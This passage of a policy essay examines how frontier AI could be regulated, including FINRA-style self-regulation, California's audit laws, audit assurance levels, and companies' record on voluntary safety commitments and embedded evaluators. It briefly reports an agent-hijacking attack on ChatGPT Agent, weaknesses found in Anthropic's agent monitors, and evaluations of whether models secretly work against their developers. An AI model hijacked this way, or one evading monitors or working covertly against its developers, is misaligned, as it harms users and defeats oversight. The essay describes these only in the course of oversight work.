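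Trump's position may be less fixed than his remarks suggest, since his administration has already forced Fable 5 off the market. He might be more likely to sign a bill that gave the power to remove models a clear legal basis than one that created a new system. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might also benefit from aligning their proposals with the White House's March legislative framework, which covers child protection, electricity prices and censorship. That might win Republican votes, but those subjects have little to do with whether a frontier model is safe to release.

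## The case for industry rules under government supervision

Few members of Congress could say what score on a biology test should keep a model off the market. AI companies employ people who could, but a company that sets its own limit may make it too lenient. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body would use that expertise to write the rules. The government would require companies to take part, and would step in if the rules were too weak or the industry body failed to enforce them.

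The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are already a partial version of this idea. Other designs would let private bodies write more of the rules, and most of these designs have a precedent in finance.

### How stockbrokers regulate themselves

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has governed American financial markets through self-regulatory organisations since 1934, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Every brokerage firm must join one of them, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), before it can trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

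FINRA writes the rules on how its members treat customers, supervise staff and keep records. To change a rule substantially, it must invite public comment and get the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA also inspects its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently expel it from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. To keep members from controlling the organisation, the SEC requires a majority of the directors to come from outside the industry.

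The evidence on how well this works is limited. Thomas reports that the SEC has compared self-regulation with alternatives and consistently found that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses. But the SEC helped build the system it was judging, and Thomas wants to copy that system.

The known failures of FINRA and its predecessor show where an industry body can go wrong, but not how much misconduct it prevents. In 1994 economists found that Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high at customers' expense. The dealers' own association, FINRA's predecessor, was supposed to be policing them. The SEC later required more diverse boards, with seats for the public. FINRA set up a whistleblower office only after Bernie Madoff's fraud came to light. Critics also say that FINRA is too secretive and has a conflict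 of interest because it spends the fines it collects.

### Four designs for AI

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposes that Congress create a new supervising agency and require the largest AI developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association through which leading developers already coordinate their work on risk. In April 2026, xAI was the only major developer that was not a member. The companies' fees would fund the Forum so that it could pay its staff market wages, and the agency would have final authority over rules and punishments.

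In Thomas's example, a model scores above a threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk. The developer then has to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are poor, the developer has to add safeguards or keep the model off the market. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing.

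The two speeds of rule-making would suit AI well. Under Thomas's plan, the Forum could immediately replace a flawed test, such as the biology test that OpenAI retired, and the agency could object afterwards.

In June 2026, Google proposed a milder plan, which Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, outlined in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. An independent organisation with industry backing and federal oversight would set safety standards for frontier models. Outside auditors would check companies against the standards, and the organisation would verify the audits. The audits would be voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could decline one.

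Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper ways to achieve those results. In the version Thomas describes, the government convenes a group of experts that sets the standards and licenses auditors, and a developer needs an auditor's approval to release a model.

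Thomas objects that the experts would have to run their own tests to find out whether the auditors' results were sound, so two sets of people would do the same work. Private regulators are also hard to judge when the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. A government can count road accidents and withdraw the licence of a private regulator whose clients have too many. But it might wait years for a single engineered epidemic, and until then a careless private regulator would have the same record as a careful one.

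California has chosen the lightest version. SB 813 sets up a scheme for designating expert verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. Both laws passed on 9 September 2026.

| Design | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who pays | Who can punish | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's frontier body | The industry-backed body, under federal oversight | Independent auditors, whose work the body verifies | Industry backs the body | Walker's summary names no penalty | No |
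| FINRA-style body | The industry body, with the agency's approval | The body itself, or auditors following its rules | AI companies, through fees | The body and the agency | Yes, above set thresholds |
| Regulatory markets | The government or its expert group | Licensed private regulators or auditors | Developers, who buy the service | The government, by withdrawing licences; auditors, by refusing approval | Yes |
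| SB 813 | Verifiers propose their methods; a state agency sets the criteria for choosing verifiers | Designated verifiers | The audited company may pay | The agency can end a verifier's designation | No |
| AB 1405 | Existing professional standards, plus state rules on independence | Registered auditors | The audited company may pay; auditors pay to register | The agency can strike off an auditor and refer it to the attorney general | Auditors must register from 2029, but the law orders no audits |

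#### What California enacted

SB 813 became much weaker before it was enacted. An early version would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Legislators weakened the defence and then removed it. By June 2026, the bill would instead have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards for auditors to apply, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The enacted text, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), does not include the commission.

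Under the final law, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must explain which tests and methods they would use, and the agency judges whether each applicant has the necessary expertise and independence. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

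AB 1405 has more force, but it regulates auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the state before they sell or carry out an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law might therefore not cover an audit that a company commissions only to satisfy the White House Accord. A registered auditor can't check systems it helped to design, or assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited work at the company during the previous 12 months.

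Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company a few days later. Auditors must state in the report what they could not examine, which would help readers to judge it. But they have to give the report only to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

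### What an auditor would have to see

All of these designs depend on auditors who can tell a safe company from an unsafe one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what auditors would need to do this. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the work, wants such audits to become normal, but the paper openly describes how far current practice falls short.

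Its central argument is that an auditor should examine the whole company, because accurate test results for one model can give a misleading picture of the company's safety. A company's best-known product might be well controlled while an unreleased model with wider permissions runs inside the company. Staff might loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the tests. The public service might be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected computer. An audit limited to released products could miss a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased prototype.

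Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the models and their safeguards, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Auditors can use records of computing use to find a large undisclosed training run, and interviews to learn whether managers overrule the safety team before a launch. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and sabotage, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

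How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much the company lets it see. The paper defines four levels of assurance:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | Rough cost | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some filters off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
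| 2 | Several months or more | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring system or the chips |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus surprise inspections and tamper-evident records from the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

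The paper recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, only a few assessments had reached level 1. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late in the year, but only if large investments began soon.

In a level 1 audit, the auditor largely has to believe what the company says, while in a level 2 audit, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. This difference matters for the designs above because a law that required "an audit" without specifying the level could leave companies free to buy the cheapest kind.

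Most evaluators get far less access and time than they need. They usually send questions to a model and read its answers, as a customer would, and they rarely have more than a few weeks. Companies sometimes change the model during the evaluation, which makes the earlier results useless. Companies also often refuse to promise not to train on the evaluator's questions, and a model that has seen the questions may pass the next test without being any safer.

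Companies have good reason to guard their secrets, because an auditor with a copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Firms negotiating a merger often solve a similar problem with "clean rooms", where a small team can study confidential material without taking it away. AI companies could let auditors work on their premises or on monitored computers, as long as the companies couldn't watch the tests. Anthropic's proposal for a law, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, would give evaluators the company's full risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluator would publish a review and say whether the company had been right to redact parts of the public version of the report.

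The fees in the table are small for a company worth more than $1 trillion, but finding people to do the work is harder. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people, including those in government, worked full-time at specialised evaluation organisations. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

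Demand for auditors is rising quickly. The Accord's signatories have to hire them by the end of December 2026, and Illinois's audit duty and the EU's Code of Practice will add to the work. Brundage and colleagues think existing organisations could not audit every frontier developer at the highest levels, but could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels with help from universities and large accounting firms. They suggest training academics and letting specialists in biology or computer security work under a lead auditor. If governments make audits compulsory before enough people can do them well, companies will probably get quick, shallow ones.

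### Auditors who depend on the companies

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from advising it, and failed to stop the fraud that destroyed Enron. Under SB 813 a verifier's fee can't depend on its findings, but both California laws let the audited company choose and pay the auditor.

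The small number of frontier developers makes this harder to fix. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. An auditor whose only clients were six AI companies paying equal fees would get almost 17 per cent of its income from each. It would need other kinds of client to get below the limit.

Auditors may also depend on developers for the means to do their work. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The free access doesn't prove that METR was lenient, but an investigator with a few dozen employees could not easily have paid for it, and OpenAI could have refused to provide it.

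One answer is to break the financial link between auditors and the developers they audit. A regulator could collect a levy from all developers, then choose and pay the auditors, or insurers could pay because they would lose money if an audit missed a serious danger. Brundage and colleagues favour urgent research into such schemes but don't choose between them, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They also want an official body to inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has done for American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. Its inspectors still find careless audits that follow procedure but could miss serious problems, so inspection would reduce the danger without removing it. A levy seems more promising, because an auditor has less reason to please a company that can't dismiss it.

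### Capture by the largest members

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A body whose members help write its rules is clearly at risk. FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI equivalent might have a dozen, each rich and politically powerful. Thomas would give every member a seat on the board. With twelve members, the board would need thirteen outside directors for outsiders to hold a majority, and many of the people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it.

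Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that an official body would at least make them argue in public. A dozen companies are also easier to watch than 3,000 brokers. He doubts that large companies would be able to use the rules to keep out small ones, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing and the added cost of obeying the rules would hardly matter to a newcomer.

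That last reply deals with rules that are too strict for small companies, but not with rules that are too weak for large ones, which are the greater danger here. If every member wants to release its next model quickly, they can all agree to an easy test, and no competitor will complain. Any objection would have to come from outside directors and the supervising agency.

The agency would therefore need experts of its own. Thomas argues that government has trouble hiring them, and that an industry body could pay them properly. But if the agency's staff can't tell whether a proposed test is too easy, they will approve whatever the industry sends them. Under supervised self-regulation, the government needs fewer experts because officials can review rules instead of writing them all. The agency still needs enough well-paid experts to reject the companies' proposals and defend that decision in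 court.

### A legal shield for a weak certificate

Voluntary schemes must give companies a reason to join, and several proposals offer protection from lawsuits. A company could then buy a cheap certificate instead of making its product safer.

In the earlier example from product law, the firm with an expected liability of $500,000 will pay $400,000 for a precaution that removes its risk. Suppose it can instead pay $300,000, the bottom of the range for a level 1 audit, for a certificate that blocks all lawsuits and doesn't require the precaution. The firm will buy the certificate and save $100,000, and the $500,000 of expected harm will fall on the victims.

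A certificate that did require the precaution would avoid this result, so the value of a shield depends on the quality of the audit. Supporters can also argue that a developer should not have to pay for every crime a customer commits with its product. Brundage and colleagues think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way the best current safeguards could not have prevented. They warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

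Another proposal would discourage weak certificates by punishing a whole group. Companies would join competing private bodies licensed by the government. If one member's carelessness cost its body the licence, every member would lose its legal protection, so careful companies would avoid a lax body. Thomas points out that this pressure would be weak in a body with few members, and proposes a minimum number of members for each body.

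California eventually chose a much weaker reward for audits. Under the enacted SB 813, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not decide the case, so a careless company can't use a certificate to escape a lawsuit. But the law doesn't require an audit, so a developer with something to hide has little reason to ask for one.

### Permission to wait for each other

The two developers in the earlier game would both gain from agreeing not to release a model before testing it fully. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they sell, and a court might treat a joint delay as one. A company can withhold a model on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it takes a greater legal risk if it first asks its rivals to do the same.

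Congress could remove much of that risk. FINRA can set common standards for rival firms because its role is written into law and the SEC supervises it. Thomas wants the same protection for an AI body. A voluntary association like today's Frontier Model Forum lacks that protection if its members agree to delay releases.

The exemption would need tight limits, because companies could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. They might delay a cheap new model that threatened their older products, or write a test that only their own models could pass. If a rule that delayed releases could take effect at once, as FINRA's minor rule changes do, companies could hold back a competing product for up to 60 days before the agency reversed the rule. Requiring the agency's approval first would be safer, with a faster procedure for emergencies.

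## How well companies have kept their voluntary commitments

A promise to test a model is easy to keep if the company was going to run the tests anyway. The promise matters more when keeping it would delay a release or send customers to a rival, because the company then has a reason to break it. The case for self-governance depends on companies keeping their promises in those situations. AI companies have been making such promises to governments since 2023, and outsiders have checked many of them, mostly by reading what the companies publish.

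Companies have generally kept their promises to publish documents and to let outsiders test models, though often late or only in part. They have been more willing to rewrite promises that could have forced them to stop or slow down.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to President Biden's administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They said they intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

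Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, says the Biden administration knew that promises alone would not be enough, according to Sanger (2026). Biden therefore followed them with an executive order, but Trump later revoked it, leaving the promises without the support they were meant to have.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

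The companies' average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed the commitments only five months before the cutoff for evidence.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that made no such products got credit anyway |
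| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 companies described what their models could do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered the teams that deal with misuse |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every kind of risk on the list |
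| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The figures on model weights come from the paper's summary. Its detailed results give an average of 23 per cent, with ten companies at zero. The whole difference is due to Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has full marks in the detailed results and zero in the summary. Protecting weights has the lowest average in both.

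These results fit the earlier point about whom safety work protects. Every company told customers what its models could do, which helps sell them. Far fewer showed that they had protected their models' weights or tested for every kind of danger on the list, work that mainly benefits the public.

#### What the score leaves out

Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, so a company could do the work but score zero if it published nothing about it. OpenAI, for example, got no point for a programme to detect insider threats. Its 2026 system card for Astra describes one, but the score doesn't show whether OpenAI set it up after 2024 or already had it. Companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret. However, at least one company got credit for each security indicator, which suggests that others could safely have published more.

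A company could also get a point while doing something that undermined the promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse, and with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Reuters later exposed Meta's guidelines on chatbots' romantic conversations with children. The promise to "protect children" was so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

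The same eight promises applied to companies in very different businesses. A company that made no audio or image generator got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, while a company that built few models of its own could get zero for failing to protect model weights. The eight companies that did generate audio or images averaged 84 per cent for labelling, which is still the best result for any promise.

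The score also doesn't measure whether signing changed companies' behaviour, because there is no comparison with what they would have done otherwise. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the promises. If so, signing may have shown the public which companies were careful without making them more careful.

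### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul commitments were more specific. In May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next international AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

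Many companies published their safety frameworks at the last moment. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Google DeepMind updated its framework, and OpenAI reported on its progress. Anthropic had published its own in 2023. Including Cohere and Naver, ten of the original 16 signatories had published frameworks. xAI's was a draft, which the company did not finish until August 2025.

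Two of the later signatories, Nvidia and the coding company Magic, also published frameworks, which brought the total to 12 out of 20 by the end of 2025. The original signatories without a framework were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

Independent reviewers rated the content of the frameworks poorly. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

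Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would accept or named a capability that would make them pause development. This weakens the Seoul promise to stop at an intolerable risk, because outsiders need a stated limit to show that a company has broken it. However, the reviewers graded the documents against demanding standards and did not check whether staff followed the frameworks. A company with a vague framework might still run good tests.

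### Two broader scorecards

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their data, their models and how customers use the models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

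The index requires specific information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, gives OpenAI zero for its explanation of how it acquired training data. The company had written that the data came from public sources, partners, users and its own trainers, which is too general to tell a reader much about its methods.

Some of the fall may be because the researchers added harder indicators and new companies to the index in 2025. A high score also does not mean a developer is safe. IBM can be very open about its models partly because they are less capable than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so it has fewer dangerous details to protect.

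The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers a wider range of company conduct. In December 2025, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including risk assessment, current harms and whistleblower policies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI that exceeds human abilities.

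The experts use public evidence and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) for the July 2025 edition, OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR and two private testing groups among its outside testers, and said they had received early and near-final versions of its o3 model. Readers can compare such answers with the system card, but cannot tell from either how freely the testers worked.

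The letter grades depend on judgement, since experts can reasonably disagree about how heavily to weigh a missing whistleblower policy against good safety tests. The institute also wants companies to do much more than they have promised, so a company may get a poor grade for breaking a commitment or only for not doing something it never promised to do.

### Promises that companies changed or disputed

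Scorecards are little help in judging what companies do when keeping a promise would hurt their business. Individual cases are more useful, although companies explain some of them better than others.

#### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer hold back on safety grounds if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

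Anthropic explained that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model partly supports this reasoning, since a leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger. But Anthropic faced competitors in 2023 too, and the pledge was valuable because it would bind the company when competition made stopping difficult. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which make no exception for a company with close rivals.

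Anthropic did announce the change instead of quietly ignoring the old policy, and it replaced the pledge with a promise of regular risk reports, some with outside review. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated AI research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The reviewers objected that a staff survey Anthropic cited had a small sample and badly framed questions, and that employees are poor at giving calibrated answers to such questions. They also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

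Anthropic therefore kept its new promise, and the public got a critical review it would not otherwise have seen. But the review could not make the company stop, whereas the old pledge might have.

#### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says its safeguards would remain stronger than the other developer's.

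The reasoning is that OpenAI's restraint may achieve little once the public can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is sometimes true, particularly when anyone can download the rival model. But the exception applies exactly when a voluntary promise is hardest to keep. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lower everybody's standards, because each would need to stay only slightly safer than the careless company.

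The requirement to acknowledge an adjustment is a protection because outsiders could hold OpenAI to it, but OpenAI would still judge for itself whether it had met the other conditions.

#### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to research how to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that it had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team.

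According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Leike claimed that OpenAI had not kept its commitment. Sam Altman replied in effect that the commitment still stood, and in the summer of 2024 he reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20 per cent of computing resources to safety.

The two promises differ in size and scope. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 units a few years later. The first promise would amount to 20 units in total, or 2 per cent of the later stock. Altman's version could amount to 200 units, but they would go to safety work across the company, and OpenAI would decide what counted. It might include running the filters on ChatGPT, for example, which would not help anyone discover how to control a more capable system. Without a published breakdown of how OpenAI uses its computing power, nobody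 outside the company can tell whether it has kept either promise.

#### Google's late report

In the White House commitments, Google promised to publish reports on its safety tests for significant new public releases. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without one. It published a short model card (similar to a system card) on 16 April and a fuller report later.

Google said the March version was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. But many people were already using the model, so the label did little to protect them. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google said it was honouring.

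Both sides could defend their reading because neither set of promises defined "release" or set a deadline for the report. Wang and colleagues' first recommendation to governments is to say exactly what a company must do and what evidence would prove that it has done so. A rule requiring developers to publish test results before any member of the public can use a model would have settled this dispute.

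Google has also withdrawn a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It made the promise in 2018, after employees protested against a military project, and removed it in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, as Wildeford reports. He thinks the change may have been justified, but he notes that companies often make bold ethical promises under public scrutiny and quietly drop them when their interests change.

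### Promises that companies kept

Companies have a better record on letting outsiders test their models. In November 2024, the American and British governments' testing institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes had run separate tests before the model's release, covering its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards worked.

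OpenAI made similar voluntary agreements with both governments. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown security flaws that American government testers found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let a criminal control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites.

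Several companies have also given an outside evaluator, METR, access to unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR was looking for signs that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. It reported that the companies had removed no important information from its report beyond the redactions it noted. METR also reported that, in a separate exercise, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

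No federal law required the companies to do any of this, and the tests found real faults. The promises were also fairly easy to keep, because skilled outside testers help a company with its own security, and none of these agreements gave them the power to stop a release.

### Are the embedded evaluators at work?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made more demanding promises. Dario Amodei said Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and that they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies then signed the White House Accord, which contains a weaker promise to use an external auditor or evaluator.

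Negotiations over the details were difficult. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

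#### Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from the AI evaluator METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval, although Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

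The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

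That is a substantial limit, because readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Still, the assessment did more than promote Anthropic. Its account of how much AI was speeding up the company's work prompted some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

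Anthropic gives its evaluators three levels of access, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Only METR has the highest level. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish without approval. SecureBio, at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR, by contrast, accepts free access to models but no other compensation.

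#### OpenAI

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the same week that California sued the company over its safety practices. The terms below come mainly from the announcements quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether monitoring would catch them | Six people for four months | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
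| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | Samples of models, records and monitoring data from that run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

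Access to training records and unreleased models is well beyond what outside testers usually get, but well short of what an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

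These restrictions matter more because OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees might now hesitate to tell evaluators about problems.

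Some critics also doubt the assessors' independence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and often approves the members of the team. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. According to thezvi, Goodfire's work looks like a contract to help OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

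OpenAI answers that the industry has no standard for embedded assessments, that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but the pilot still falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI had signed agreements by mid-November, but nobody had yet announced when Apollo's four months would begin, according to The Geek's Russian-language report *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

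Thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. The programme could reveal serious faults in OpenAI's models, but the public would still have to rely on the company's word about whether it keeps its commitments.

### The evidence that would settle the question

Checking whether a company kept a promise is easier than proving that its model is safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to predict from a test how a model will behave in other settings. An evaluator with good access could still find out whether a company ran the test it had promised and what managers did with the result.

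An evaluator would need to know when the company finished testing each release, when managers approved it, when the public got access and when the company published its report. With those dates, the evaluator could count how often testing ended after launch. The evaluator would also need to know how much computing power the company used for safety research, under a definition of such research that the company could not change from year to year.

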